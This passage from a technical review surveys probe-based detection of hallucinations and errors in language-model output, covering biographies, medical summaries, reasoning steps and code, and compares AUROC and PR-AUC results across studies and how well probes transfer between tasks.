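In biographies written by Mistral 7B, 29% of the claims were false. The head reached a PR-AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.50 for CCP and 0.54 for a neural network on hidden states like the one Azaria and Mitchell used. Without further training, it also beat that network on six of seven other subjects, including films, books and inventions, and was 0.01 behind on the seventh, landmarks.

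Shelmanov and colleagues then gave the same transformer different inputs. On validation data, it scored 0.582 with hidden states alone and 0.642 with attention weights and token probabilities. Adding hidden states to the latter lowered the score to 0.589. The versions with hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the data, while those with attention weights sometimes did not overfit even after ten.

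This result challenges the use of hidden states, but it may have more to do with the size of the classifier. A transformer with millions of parameters can easily memorise the details of a topic from thousands of numbers per token. A strongly regularised linear probe on hidden states would have been less prone to this, but the comparison did not include one.

In *Gaokerena*, Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to two Persian medical models with 8 billion parameters. They first translated the English training data, but this changed some meanings and made it hard to match claims to tokens. Instead, they had both models answer 1,600 medical questions in Persian and extracted the claims in Persian. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the claims. For each model, it found about 18% of the claims it could decide on to be false. The resulting heads use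 attention weights and token probabilities and give one score per claim.

They also ran three models five times each on a medical entrance exam. One of them, Med-Gemma, chose the same option in all five runs for each of the 168 questions, but only 37.5% of its answers were correct. A detector based on disagreement between those runs would have missed all of its errors.

### Entities scored as the model writes

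*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* argues for scoring entities, such as names, dates and citations, instead of claims. Entities have clear boundaries in the text, and a probe can score them before the sentence ends. The paper also argues that false claims usually contain an invented or misused entity.

Entity scores can miss errors in how real entities are related. The researchers partly avoided this by letting their labelling model mark longer phrases, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". Half of the marked spans had five tokens or fewer, but one in ten had 13 or more, so some of the "entities" are claims.

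The researchers collected errors by asking models for as many specific details as possible on topics including science, law and the lives of famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The last two labels counted as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail could be mislabelled. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 labels. In a separate test, the researchers inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling procedure caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities it checked.

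The training loss for the probe combines two terms:

loss = (1 − ω) · token loss + ω · span loss

The token loss compares every token's score with its label. The span loss uses only the highest score within each entity. If the probe gives "in" a score of 0.1 and "1910" a score of 0.8, the token loss includes a penalty of −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 for "in", although that word is not the mistake. The span loss is only −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22. During training, the span loss's weight, ω, rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and then from the highest-scoring token in each entity.

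The researchers trained a linear probe and a LoRA probe. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, adds small trainable matrices to the language model's layers, so training the probe also changes the model's hidden states. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test data | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long answers | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
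| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH, worked solutions | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The paper's main comparison, 0.90 against 0.71, uses the LoRA probe. The linear probe, which leaves the language model unchanged, achieves about four-fifths of that gain.

The LoRA probe can also make the model's answers worse. On Llama-3.1-8B, the default version lowered accuracy on MMLU exam questions from 70.9% to 67.4%, and a judging model rated its answers better than the original model's in only 34.4% of comparisons. Penalising changes to the output probabilities during training removed both problems and lowered the AUROC only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.890.

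Semantic entropy may have been at a disadvantage on long answers. The researchers sampled ten continuations from the text just before each entity, and these can mention different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about each claim separately.

On short answers, the results are less one-sided than the table suggests. With Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy scored 0.938 on TriviaQA, higher than the linear probe's 0.918. The test also excluded every question on which the five sampled answers were a mix of right and wrong, which probably made the remaining questions easier to separate. On MATH, semantic entropy scored slightly higher than the 8B model's linear probe, 0.852 to 0.845. The probes' results on mathematics are still impressive, because the probes had no mathematical training data. The solutions contain no named entities to score,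 so the researchers gave each solution the highest score of any token in it.

Short answers take much less work to label, but they make poor training data for this task. A linear probe trained only on TriviaQA scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than one trained on long answers. Asking the model whether a sentence quoted from one of its long answers contained a hallucination worked even less well, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.68.

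### Text that has to match a source

In a summary, an error is usually a statement that the source document doesn't support. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2024) trained some of the earlier probes for marking individual spans as errors, using three tasks where the output had to agree with a given text. On two of the three tasks, probes trained for that task marked spans at least as well as an expert annotator. Probes did poorly on tasks they weren't trained for, and those trained on errors that people inserted did not work well on errors that models made.

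In *Reverse Probing*, Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026) looked for unsupported statements in summaries for hospital patients. They used 100 summaries by doctors and 100 by a language model, in which medical experts had marked everything that the hospital record did not support. They ran each summary through a language model twice, once with the record and once without. Including the record should raise the probability of a word such as "metoprolol" if the word comes from the record, and make little difference if it has no basis there.

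The classifier receives up to 886 features per token, including attention to the record, summary statistics of the hidden states, and the change in the model's raw output scores between the two passes. It therefore uses much more information than a hidden-state probe. The change in output scores was the most consistently useful feature. Processing 100 summaries took under 20 minutes, compared with about seven hours for methods that sample repeatedly.

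The table shows results for two medical language models, with gradient-boosted trees as the classifier. Unsupported tokens made up 7.3% of the tokens in the doctors' summaries and 2.05% in the generated ones.

| Model and summaries | AUROC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B, doctors' | 0.891 | 0.548 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B, doctors' | 0.883 | 0.498 |
| BioMistral-7B, generated | 0.882 | 0.232 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B, generated | 0.936 | 0.289 |

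The highest AUROC comes with one of the lowest PR-AUCs. With 48 supported tokens for every unsupported one, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections, which lowers PR-AUC. The rarity of errors doesn't by itself raise AUROC, which compares one unsupported token with one supported token at a time, although Xiao and colleagues say that it does.

The datasets are small, with about 20 summaries in each test set. The labels show whether the record supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. If a doctor wrote something correct that was missing from the record, the experts would have marked it as unsupported.

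### Why the AUROCs cannot be ranked

The table shows why the scores don't support ranking clinical summaries as the easiest to check and biographies as the hardest.

| Study | Unit | What counts as wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Rewritten claim | Wikipedia does not support it | AUROC 0.73–0.76 |
| *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* | Entity | Web search does not confirm it | AUROC 0.87–0.90 on LongFact with the 70B model |
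| Shelmanov and colleagues | Claim in place | GPT-4o judges it unsupported | PR-AUC 0.66 on biographies |
| Xiao and colleagues | Token | The hospital record does not support it | AUROC 0.88–0.94 |

Whether a test scores tokens or claims determines which pairs the AUROC compares. An unsupported ten-token phrase counts ten times in a test on tokens but once in a test on claims. A test on tokens also includes many ordinary words that are easy to recognise as harmless.

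Different labels can give a probe a different score on the same text. SpanUQ's AUROCs, for example, measure how well it predicts disagreement between samples, not factual errors. Noisy labels usually lower the score a good detector can reach, and the amount of noise differs between studies.

How well false statements can be detected also depends on the text. A model that invents details about obscure people may make errors that are easier to spot than the subtle mistakes of a model that gets most facts right. With the same 70B model, the AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.60 on medical answers to 0.81 on trivia, a larger difference than the gap between most of the methods.

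A comparison between two detectors is reliable only if both are tested on the same items and against the same labels. Even then, the result may not hold for other kinds of text.

### From AUROC to false alarms

Take 1,000 sentences, of which 100 are false. To estimate how many false alarms a probe would raise, assume that the scores of the true sentences follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The false sentences have the same spread but a higher mean, d. These are raw scores before conversion to probabilities. Then

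AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to d ≈ 0.95, and an AUROC of 0.90 to d ≈ 1.81. The table shows two ways to set the cut-off for flagging a sentence.

| Cut-off | Result | AUROC 0.75 | AUROC 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag 10% of true sentences | False sentences caught | 37 | 70 |
| | False alarms | 90 | 90 |
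| | Share of flags that are correct | 29% | 44% |
| Catch 80% of false sentences | False sentences caught | 80 | 80 |
| | False alarms | 410 | 149 |
| | Share of flags that are correct | 16% | 35% |

With a probe whose AUROC is 0.75, a reader has to check 490 sentences, almost half the text, to catch 80 of the 100 errors. With a probe at 0.90, the reader has to check 229, most of which contain no error.

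The formula assumes that scores follow normal distributions, which real scores need not do, but its prediction matches at least one result well. On LongFact, the LoRA probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.905 and caught 72% of hallucinated entities while flagging 10% of supported ones. The formula also gives 72% for that AUROC and false-positive rate.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how many sentences are false. If only 20 of the 1,000 sentences were false, the probe with an AUROC of 0.90 would flag 14 of them at the first cut-off, along with 98 true sentences, so only one flag in eight would be correct.

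Stopping the model when a score is high has a similar drawback, since it also prevents some correct answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* tests this by replacing an answer with "I don't know" if any token's score exceeds 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B's attempted answers from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, and correct answers fell from about 212 to 96.

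## Do probes work at the ends of reasoning steps and lines of code?

Each sentence in a biography is right or wrong on its own, but a step in a calculation also affects everything after it. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.2 3B for the profit or loss on a book sold for 25.75, if selling it for 27.50 gives a 10% profit. The model correctly worked out that the book had cost 27.50 / 1.10 = 25.00. It then set out to calculate "the loss" and answered 3% loss. The right answer is 3% profit, since 25.75 is more than 25.00.

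A probe at the end of the first step could have any of three targets. A probe for whether the step is correct should give a high score, because the step is valid. A probe for whether the final answer is correct should give a low score, because the solution ends in a wrong answer. A probe for the chance of success from that point should give a score in between, because the model could still have continued correctly. The targets also differ after a mistake. If the model had later corrected the step about the loss by stating that 25.75 exceeds the cost, the final answer would have been right, but that step would still have been wrong.

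*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) includes such repairs in its scoring. At the boundary after each step, it estimates the probability α that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning and the probability β that it repairs an existing error. If g is the probability that the reasoning contains no unresolved error, then

g after the step = g before · (1 − α) + (1 − g before) · β

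Before the first step, g is 1. A step with α = 0.3 lowers it to 0.7. If the next step has α = 0 and β = 0.5, g rises to 0.85.

Paying people to label individual steps is expensive. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States* trains a small transformer on hidden states to score steps, using labels from either a larger language model or the model that wrote the solution. Having the model label its own steps is cheaper, but those labels miss any error it can't detect.

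### Is the answer so far correct?

A probe that reads only the question may get little useful information from a mathematics problem. According to *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), earlier probes of this kind predicted success on trivia better than chance but had more trouble with mathematical reasoning. Probes can read reasoning models at many later points, because these models write long working before they answer, and often reach an answer, check it and try another approach.

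Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split a reasoning model's working into paragraphs at blank lines and started a new chunk at each paragraph containing a word such as "wait" or "alternatively". They used another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to extract the answer from each chunk and compare it with the reference answer. They merged chunks without an answer into a neighbouring chunk that had one. The probe uses the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's last token to estimate whether the chunk's answer is correct, but it doesn't evaluate the steps that led to that answer.

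On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, probes had an AUROC of 0.82 for GSM8K (school arithmetic), 0.84 for MATH and 0.80 for AIME, a harder mathematics competition, but only 0.67 for logic puzzles. The paper describes calibration errors as below 0.1, which is true for most of its 24 combinations of model and dataset, but three were between 0.13 and 0.14. Probes trained on GSM8K worked almost as well on MATH, and vice versa. On AIME, these probes still ranked answers better than chance, but their calibration errors rose to 0.25 and 0.28.

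Zhang and colleagues then stopped the model once the probe was confident enough in an answer. This cut token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy, so the model had often kept reasoning for longer than it needed to. A probe on an ordinary Llama model of the same size did much worse on MATH. The researchers suggest that training on long solutions strengthens the signal, but the gap could also arise because the two models wrote very different texts.

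### The end of the first correct solution

In *ROM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to stop a model when further reasoning is redundant. To label the reasoning, GPT-4o splits it into solutions that each end with an explicit answer. A check that arrives at an answer counts as a new solution, even if the answer hasn't changed. GPT-4o then confirms that each proposed last step states an answer and that each split separates two complete pieces of reasoning. The boundary where reasoning becomes redundant is the end of the first correct solution. When people marked 100 responses without seeing these labels, they chose the same solution in 90.

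To test whether hidden states change at this boundary, the researchers took the 20 tokens on each side of it in 61 responses to MATH problems. They used a linear probe on layer 32 of Qwen3-8B to predict which side each token came from, keeping all tokens from one response in the same data split. Another model, QwQ, wrote the responses, and Qwen3-8B only processed them.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
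|---|---|
| Hidden states | 85.9% |
| Position in the response and response length | 50.3% |
| Hidden states with position removed | 86.4% |
| Hidden states, same positions on both sides | 86.1% |
| Words and pairs of words | 63.4% |
| Hidden states with word features removed | 84.6% |
| Hidden states, boundaries taken from other responses | 48.5% |

To control for position or wording, Wang and colleagues used a linear regression to predict the hidden states from those features, then trained the probe on the residuals. The position control is a weak test because tokens within 20 places of the same boundary have almost the same position in a long response, so position could hardly have separated them. The word control is more useful, since phrases such as "Therefore, the answer is" tend to come just before the boundary. But it covers only single words and word pairs, and a linear regression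 can't remove all the information a hidden state contains about them.

The larger problem is that the labels hardly distinguish the end of the first correct solution from the end of the first solution. In 273 of the 284 responses in the full training set, the first solution was already correct. A probe could therefore reach 86% by recognising that one attempt had finished and another had begun.

The full detector's scores separated later attempts from first ones with an AUROC of 0.78, even after the researchers accounted for token position. On 15 responses in which the model made a mistake and then corrected it, the detector stopped the model too early two-thirds of the time. The researchers then added training examples in which a wrong solution came before a correct one, many of which GPT-4o had rewritten to contain an error. This lowered the AUROC to 0.53 and the share of early stops to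 13%.

A separate test comes closer to measuring correctness. It compares the 20 tokens that follow each of 696 correct solutions with the 20 that follow each of 29 incorrect ones. A hidden-state probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, while a classifier that used only words reached 0.54. The probe still reached 0.85, with a lower bound of 0.71, in 11 responses that contained both correct and incorrect solutions, which rules out differences between problems as the explanation.

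This is better evidence than the 86% figure that hidden states distinguish right answers from wrong ones. However, the data include only 29 incorrect endings, and the probe reads hidden states from after the answer. QwQ may already have started to express doubt by then, in phrasing too varied for a word classifier to learn from so few examples. The result therefore doesn't show how well a probe would work at the last token of the solution.

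### Will the final answer be correct?

One can estimate the chance of success from a given point by restarting the model there many times. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) does this at every token of a response. At each position, the method takes the most probable next tokens, samples several continuations from each, and weights each final answer by the probability of the token that led to it. Suppose the next word in the book problem is "loss" with probability 0.6 and "profit" with probability 0.4. If 5% of continuations from "loss" and 90% from "profit" end with the right answer, the overall probability of the right answer is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.39.

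The paper found single tokens in GPT-3.5's responses after which the model's confidence in an answer suddenly rose from low to high. Analysing one response this way takes millions of tokens, so Zur and colleagues tested whether a linear probe could predict the distribution of final answers from a single hidden state. They used ten multiple-choice algebra problems and measured the probe's error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match. On held-out tokens, the error was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer.

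They then gave the same text to Gemma-2 2B and trained a probe on its hidden states to predict Llama's answers, with an error of 0.19. The text alone therefore contains much of the information, and Llama's hidden states seem to add some that is specific to Llama. But Gemma is the smaller model and may represent the problem less well. Holding out tokens instead of whole problems also made the task easier.

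The same researchers tested how easily they could change the model's answer. They averaged the hidden states of 500 responses that reached a chosen answer, subtracted the average of 500 that did not, and added the difference to the model's hidden states as it wrote. In the book problem, this often steered the model to "3% profit" before it had written "loss", but almost never worked after that word.

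Across token positions, the logarithm of steering success correlated with the logarithm of the answer's original probability, at 0.57 in this problem and 0.64 on average over four problems. This supports the claim that it is hard to steer a model towards an answer that has become very improbable, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that models are easiest to steer when they are uncertain. The model's answers were also split on all four problems, with the most common answer appearing in four to six of ten samples.

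### Finding the step where a solution fails

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, used restarts on a much larger scale. They had two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, solve hard mathematics problems. They split the solutions at blank lines and merged short pieces until every step had at least 400 tokens. They then sampled 8 or 16 continuations from the start and from about every second step, and recorded the share that reached the right answer.

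A low share doesn't always mean the solution has failed for good, because the model may correct itself later. The researchers therefore take the highest share at the current step or any later one. They count a wrong solution as lost at the first step where this maximum is 0.1 or less. For example, if the shares for steps 0 to 5 are 0.5, 0.625, 0, 0.25, 0 and 0, where step 0 is the question, the maxima are 0.625, 0.625, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0. The solution is lost at step 4, even though none of the continuations from step 2 succeeded.

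For most of the wrong solutions, the model almost never solved the problem, even when it continued from the start. For others, it could reach a correct answer at first but almost never could after a later step. The rest could still have ended correctly at every step the researchers tested.

A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was correct reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or went back, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. The researchers had decided in advance that only a gain of at least 0.05 over this classifier would count as evidence that the probe used information from the hidden states. The gains of 0.03 and 0.04 were statistically reliable but below that threshold.

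The probe was also worse at detecting the more serious failures. On the 8B model, it gave 81% of the solutions that were lost partway at least a 0.5 probability of being correct, and 47% of those that could still have been saved. Another probe, trained on the share of continuations that succeeded, tended to score the lost solutions lower than the recoverable ones. Both probes used the same hidden states, so the difference came from their training. A low score from a probe for final correctness therefore doesn't indicate whether another attempt from the same point would help.

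It was even harder to find the step where a solution was lost. The researchers compared their probes with a rule that always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the way through, usually late, and counted a prediction as right if it was within two steps. On 2,289 solutions by the 4B model, a probe trained for this task never beat the rule in ten runs. The average of five such probes beat it under one of two training settings. The labels rely on 8 samples, which give only a rough estimate of the chance of success, and the researchers suspect that this noise hid some of what the probes had learned.

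### Lines of code

A program's correctness is easier to label than a paragraph's because the program can be run against tests. For the master's thesis *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) had four open models write ten programs for each of 1,055 algorithm problems and 1,140 tasks that require software libraries. A program counted as correct if it passed every test. Each probe read the last layer at the first or last token of either the response or the code.

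These single-token probes gave the best results, with an AUROC of up to 0.90 on the algorithm problems. Choosing informative tokens automatically or processing a sequence of hidden states with a recurrent network did not consistently improve the results. The thesis also reports an F1 score of up to 0.96, which is less informative because most of the programs were correct. One of the models, Nemotron, wrote 4,641 correct programs and 663 that failed. If correct programs are the positive class, labeling every program correct would give an F1 of 0.93.

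Tests show that a program is wrong but not which line is at fault. Klassert labeled lines by having another language model repair each failed program with as few changes as possible. The process allowed up to four attempts and kept the first repair that passed the tests. Any line that the repair changed counts as faulty. If the repair only inserted a line, the nearest line after the insertion counts as faulty instead. In a manual check of 100 programs, the labels matched the location of the bug in nearly 90%.

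Such labels are not always unique. If a program counts from 1 where it should count from 0, a programmer can fix it by changing either the starting value or the later lines that use the counter. Each of those lines may be reasonable on its own, just as a valid step can be part of a failed solution.

Predicting faulty lines in a mixture of correct and incorrect programs was much harder than judging whole programs. With programs already known to be wrong, the best setting put a faulty line among its top three in 81% of cases. This result alone doesn't show that a probe can find bugs, because random picks can also do well when many lines are faulty. In the known-wrong programs by Qwen3-Coder, 41.6% of lines were labelled faulty. If every program had this share, three lines picked at random would include a faulty one about 80% of the time. For GPT-OSS-20B, with 17.1% faulty lines, the figure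 would be 43%. The true rates for random picks are probably lower, because some programs contain far more faulty lines than others.

Klassert also describes PtTrust, a detector by Huang and colleagues that takes the hidden states at only the line-break token ending each line of code and compresses them before classifying them. A version trained on Python also detected errors in Java. Huang and colleagues tested PtTrust mainly on repairing, translating and editing code. Klassert objects that useful information may appear earlier in a line, and uses every token for the thesis's line-level work.

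### Segment ends compared with every token

Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of positions. They trained a probe to predict a chunk's answer from the ends of earlier paragraphs in the same chunk. Accuracy rose from about 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk to 69% halfway, 74% at the 95% mark and a peak of 79% near the end. Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths. These positions are all paragraph ends, so the rise shows that being closer to the answer helps, but not whether reading at a boundary does.

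In the book problem, the answer changed at "loss", in the middle of a sentence. A detector would need to read within sentences to catch the moment when a model commits to an answer, but it could judge the finished result later. Zur and colleagues found that responses with different answers were easiest to tell apart near the end of the text, where the answer had probably already appeared, rather than at the tokens where the distribution of answers had shifted.

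Other useful information may also be scattered through the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) copied the hidden state of each token in a worked solution into a second run, in which the model had to answer without working. This produced the right answer for 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B, including some from solutions that had ended in a wrong answer. Linear probes predicted which states would produce the right answer, with average AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.80 over 25 tasks. Predicting this is different from predicting whether the step or the final answer is correct, but a probe that read only the last token would miss any such states earlier in the solution.

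*ROM* combines the two approaches. Its detector scores every token using the hidden states so far. When the score passes 0.5, the program goes back to the nearest line break or sentence end and has the model give its final answer. Across five models and five sets of problems, this shortened responses by 28% to 77%, and accuracy did not fall in 22 of 25 cases. Cutting the same amount of text regardless of content lowered accuracy by 5 to 20 percentage points.

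Most of the benefit seems to come from the detector. On 100 held-out MATH problems with Qwen3-8B, cutting at the token where the detector fired gave 89.7% accuracy and 2,573 tokens per response. Going back to a boundary before cutting gave 90.7% and 2,412 tokens, but the one-point difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error. With a linear classifier in place of its recurrent network, the detector rarely fired, and responses grew to 4,105 tokens. A simple probe could separate the tokens on either side of a known boundary, but finding that boundary in running text required a detector that combined evidence over many tokens.

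A probe at the end of a step may also pick up how far the solution has progressed. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reads the token just before each "Step" marker, and its probes for individual steps also worked on solutions without these markers. Information about progress could help a probe predict late failures for the same reason that the length rule predicts them.

The negative result of Subhnil and colleagues also comes from an imperfect test of step ends. They probed one token per step, at or before the step's last token, and in about half of the solutions the hidden state used for the final step came from an earlier step. They did not repeat the analysis with corrected positions, so a probe at the true end of each step might locate failures better.

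## Does a probe trained on one task work on another?

Most of the results so far come from probes trained and tested on the same kind of data. Chatbot users don't keep to the topics, languages or answer formats of a training set, so a practical probe has to work despite at least some of the changes listed in this table.

| Change | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Biographies | Histories of cities |
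| Task format | "When did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?" | "Did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize in 1910?" |
| Language | Questions in English | Similar questions in French |
| Answer length | Answers of a few words | Answers of several paragraphs |
| Generating model | Text by the model that supplies the hidden states | Text by a different model |

A fair test makes one of these changes and keeps everything else the same, including the position and layer of the hidden state, the number of training examples and the way answers are labelled. It also needs a second probe trained on the new task, for comparison. If the transferred probe has an AUROC of 0.65 and the second probe reaches 0.85, the probe has transferred poorly, but if both reach 0.65, the new task is simply harder. The test questions also have to be new. If the training set contains a French question about Curie's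 second prize and the test set contains its Russian translation, the probe may do well only because it has learned that the model gets this fact wrong.

Few studies meet all these conditions. In particular, a change of format usually brings a change of topic and labelling method too.

### A new dataset or a new format

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey and colleagues investigated which parts of a probe's design account for its results. They used seven question-answering benchmarks in three formats. TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA ask for short answers about trivia, science and little-known entities. BoolQ and StrategyQA ask yes–no questions, and ARC and CommonsenseQA are multiple choice. For each benchmark, they ran about 1,000 questions through each of five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, labelled the model's answers and trained probes on 80% of them.

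The 19 inputs they compared include the last layer's hidden state at the last token, averages of the hidden states, attention weights and token probabilities. One input, the lookback ratio, measures how the model divides its attention between the prompt and its answer so far. Another, internal variance, consists of only three numbers: the circular variance and log-determinant from the researchers' earlier detector, and the next-token entropy.

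When training and test questions came from the same benchmark, the raw signals did best. The mean AUROC across benchmarks and models was 0.819 for the last token's hidden state, 0.824 for the lookback ratio and 0.756 for internal variance. Averaging the hidden states over all tokens and layers gave 0.828, so including the earlier tokens does little harm when the answer is this short.

The researchers then tested each probe on the other benchmarks. The table shows average AUROCs for Qwen3-8B.

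| Input | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Average hidden state | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Last token's hidden state | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Attention weights | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| Internal variance | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.639 | 0.588 |

A probe on the last token's hidden state worked well on other datasets in the same format but was only slightly above chance in a new format. Internal variance did almost equally well in both formats. Its linear probe has three inputs and fits only four parameters, so it has little capacity to learn features specific to trivia questions. The lookback ratio fell from first place to near chance, perhaps because it depends on the prompt's length and layout.

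Even a probe with few inputs can fail to transfer. A probe using only entropy scored 0.421 in a new format, worse than guessing. With a single input, a linear probe learns little more than whether high values go with right or wrong answers. Srey and colleagues found that this relationship could reverse between benchmarks for each of the two dispersion measures, and the same may have happened with entropy.

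These figures come from one model. On another, Gemma 3 12B, hidden states and attention weights again lost much of their advantage in a new format, but the ranking of the inputs was quite different. The labeling method also differed between formats. A language model judged the short answers, while a program checked the others against an answer key.

The paper recommends linear probes, labels from a judging model and prompts that ask for a direct answer. Small neural networks improved results from weak inputs but added little when given hidden states, and they generally did worse than linear probes on new benchmarks. Among probes trained on different labels for the same short answers, those trained on the judging model's labels consistently had the highest AUROCs. Those labels were also closer to human judgments. On SciQ, a human annotator agreed with the judging model on 94% of answers, but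 with Rouge-L, a word-overlap score, on only 55%. Asking for one sentence of reasoning before the answer generally made errors harder to detect, although it did not make the answers less accurate.

The transfer tests did not vary the labels, the prompts or the number of training examples, so they don't show whether changing any of these helps on a new task. However, Kossen and colleagues found that entropy labels transferred better than correctness labels. Within a benchmark, 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough for most of the gain, but a larger set might still help on other benchmarks.

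### One direction or several?

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) argue in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* that a model's hidden states represent uncertainty along several directions. They trained linear probes on 16 datasets covering factual recall, science, common sense, mathematics, code and questions with lists of answers. Each probe reads the hidden state at the end of the question and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. If the model had a single internal signal of uncertainty, probes trained on different tasks should all find roughly the same direction.

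Most probes had an accuracy near 50% on datasets they weren't trained on. The exceptions were mathematics and factual questions, where a probe trained on a related dataset sometimes did as well as one trained on the dataset being tested. Two probes' weight vectors were also usually almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity close to zero.

The cosine similarities are weaker evidence than they seem. Many entries of a hidden state rise and fall together, so probes with different weights can produce the same scores. For example, if two entries are always equal, probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) on those entries give identical scores, although their cosine similarity is 0. Noise in a small training set can also give two probes for the same task quite different weights.

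Another drawback of accuracy is that it depends on the cut-off between right and wrong. A probe may rank the answers to a new task well but put nearly all of them on one side of the cut-off. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (Ha and Vo, 2025) reports both accuracy and AUROC, which measures only the ranking. On RACE, a reading-comprehension test, a Mistral 7B probe trained on RACE itself had an accuracy of 0.717 and an AUROC of 0.786. A probe trained on MMLU exam questions had an accuracy of 0.587 and an AUROC of 0.731. The MMLU probe's margin above 0.5 was therefore 60% smaller than the RACE probe's in accuracy, but only about 20% smaller in AUROC.

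The best evidence for separate directions is the AUROC of 0.603 that Srey and colleagues measured in new formats, because a misplaced cut-off can't explain it. Ha and Vo cite contrary evidence from Liu and colleagues (2024), whose probes, trained on many datasets at once, worked reasonably well on other tasks. Liu and colleagues concluded that sufficiently varied training data can reveal a general direction for truth. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* also supports a shared signal, because its entity probes worked on mathematics without any mathematical training data.

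A probe that works on an unrelated task must be using something the two tasks share. A probe can still fail when the tasks share a feature, because its training data may have made a task-specific feature more useful. The failures therefore don't rule out a general direction, but they show that training on one dataset often doesn't find one.

More varied training data should then help. Ha and Vo's results for Llama 2 7B provide a small test of this, with three multiple-choice and three short-answer datasets. SWAG tests whether a model can pick the most likely next event, SQuAD tests reading comprehension, and Winogrande tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The table shows AUROCs for probes trained on the same dataset they were tested on, on one other dataset in the same format (whichever of the two worked better), and on both of the others.

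| Test dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the better of the other two | Trained on both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.718 | 0.663 | 0.682 |
| RACE | 0.746 | 0.671 | 0.684 |
| SWAG | 0.776 | 0.547 | 0.548 |
| TriviaQA | 0.796 | 0.669 | 0.659 |
| SQuAD | 0.798 | 0.733 | 0.735 |
| Winogrande | 0.777 | 0.553 | 0.569 |

Adding the weaker dataset changed the AUROC by −0.010 to +0.019, so most of the gap to a probe trained on the test dataset remained. Two datasets provide little variety, though, and Liu and colleagues used many more.

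Srey and colleagues trained one internal-variance probe on all seven benchmarks and compared it with the average of three probes, each trained on one format. They tested both on claims from long answers. The pooled probe did better on Qwen3-8B, with an AUROC of 0.681 against 0.649, and worse by less than 0.01 on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both methods use all the benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't measure how much pooling improves on training with a single benchmark.

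The signal does not seem much easier to find in larger models. The accuracies that Cohen and colleagues report for the 16 datasets average 0.674 for Llama 3.2 1B, 0.680 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.687 for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also conclude that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes probes more accurate and helps them transfer. By the same average, instruction tuning raised accuracy from 0.687 to 0.725 for Llama 3.1 8B but barely changed it for Qwen3-14B, from 0.723 to 0.720. These averages use the best layer for each dataset, whereas the paper's own comparison averages over the datasets at each layer.

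### Adding features that should mean the same everywhere

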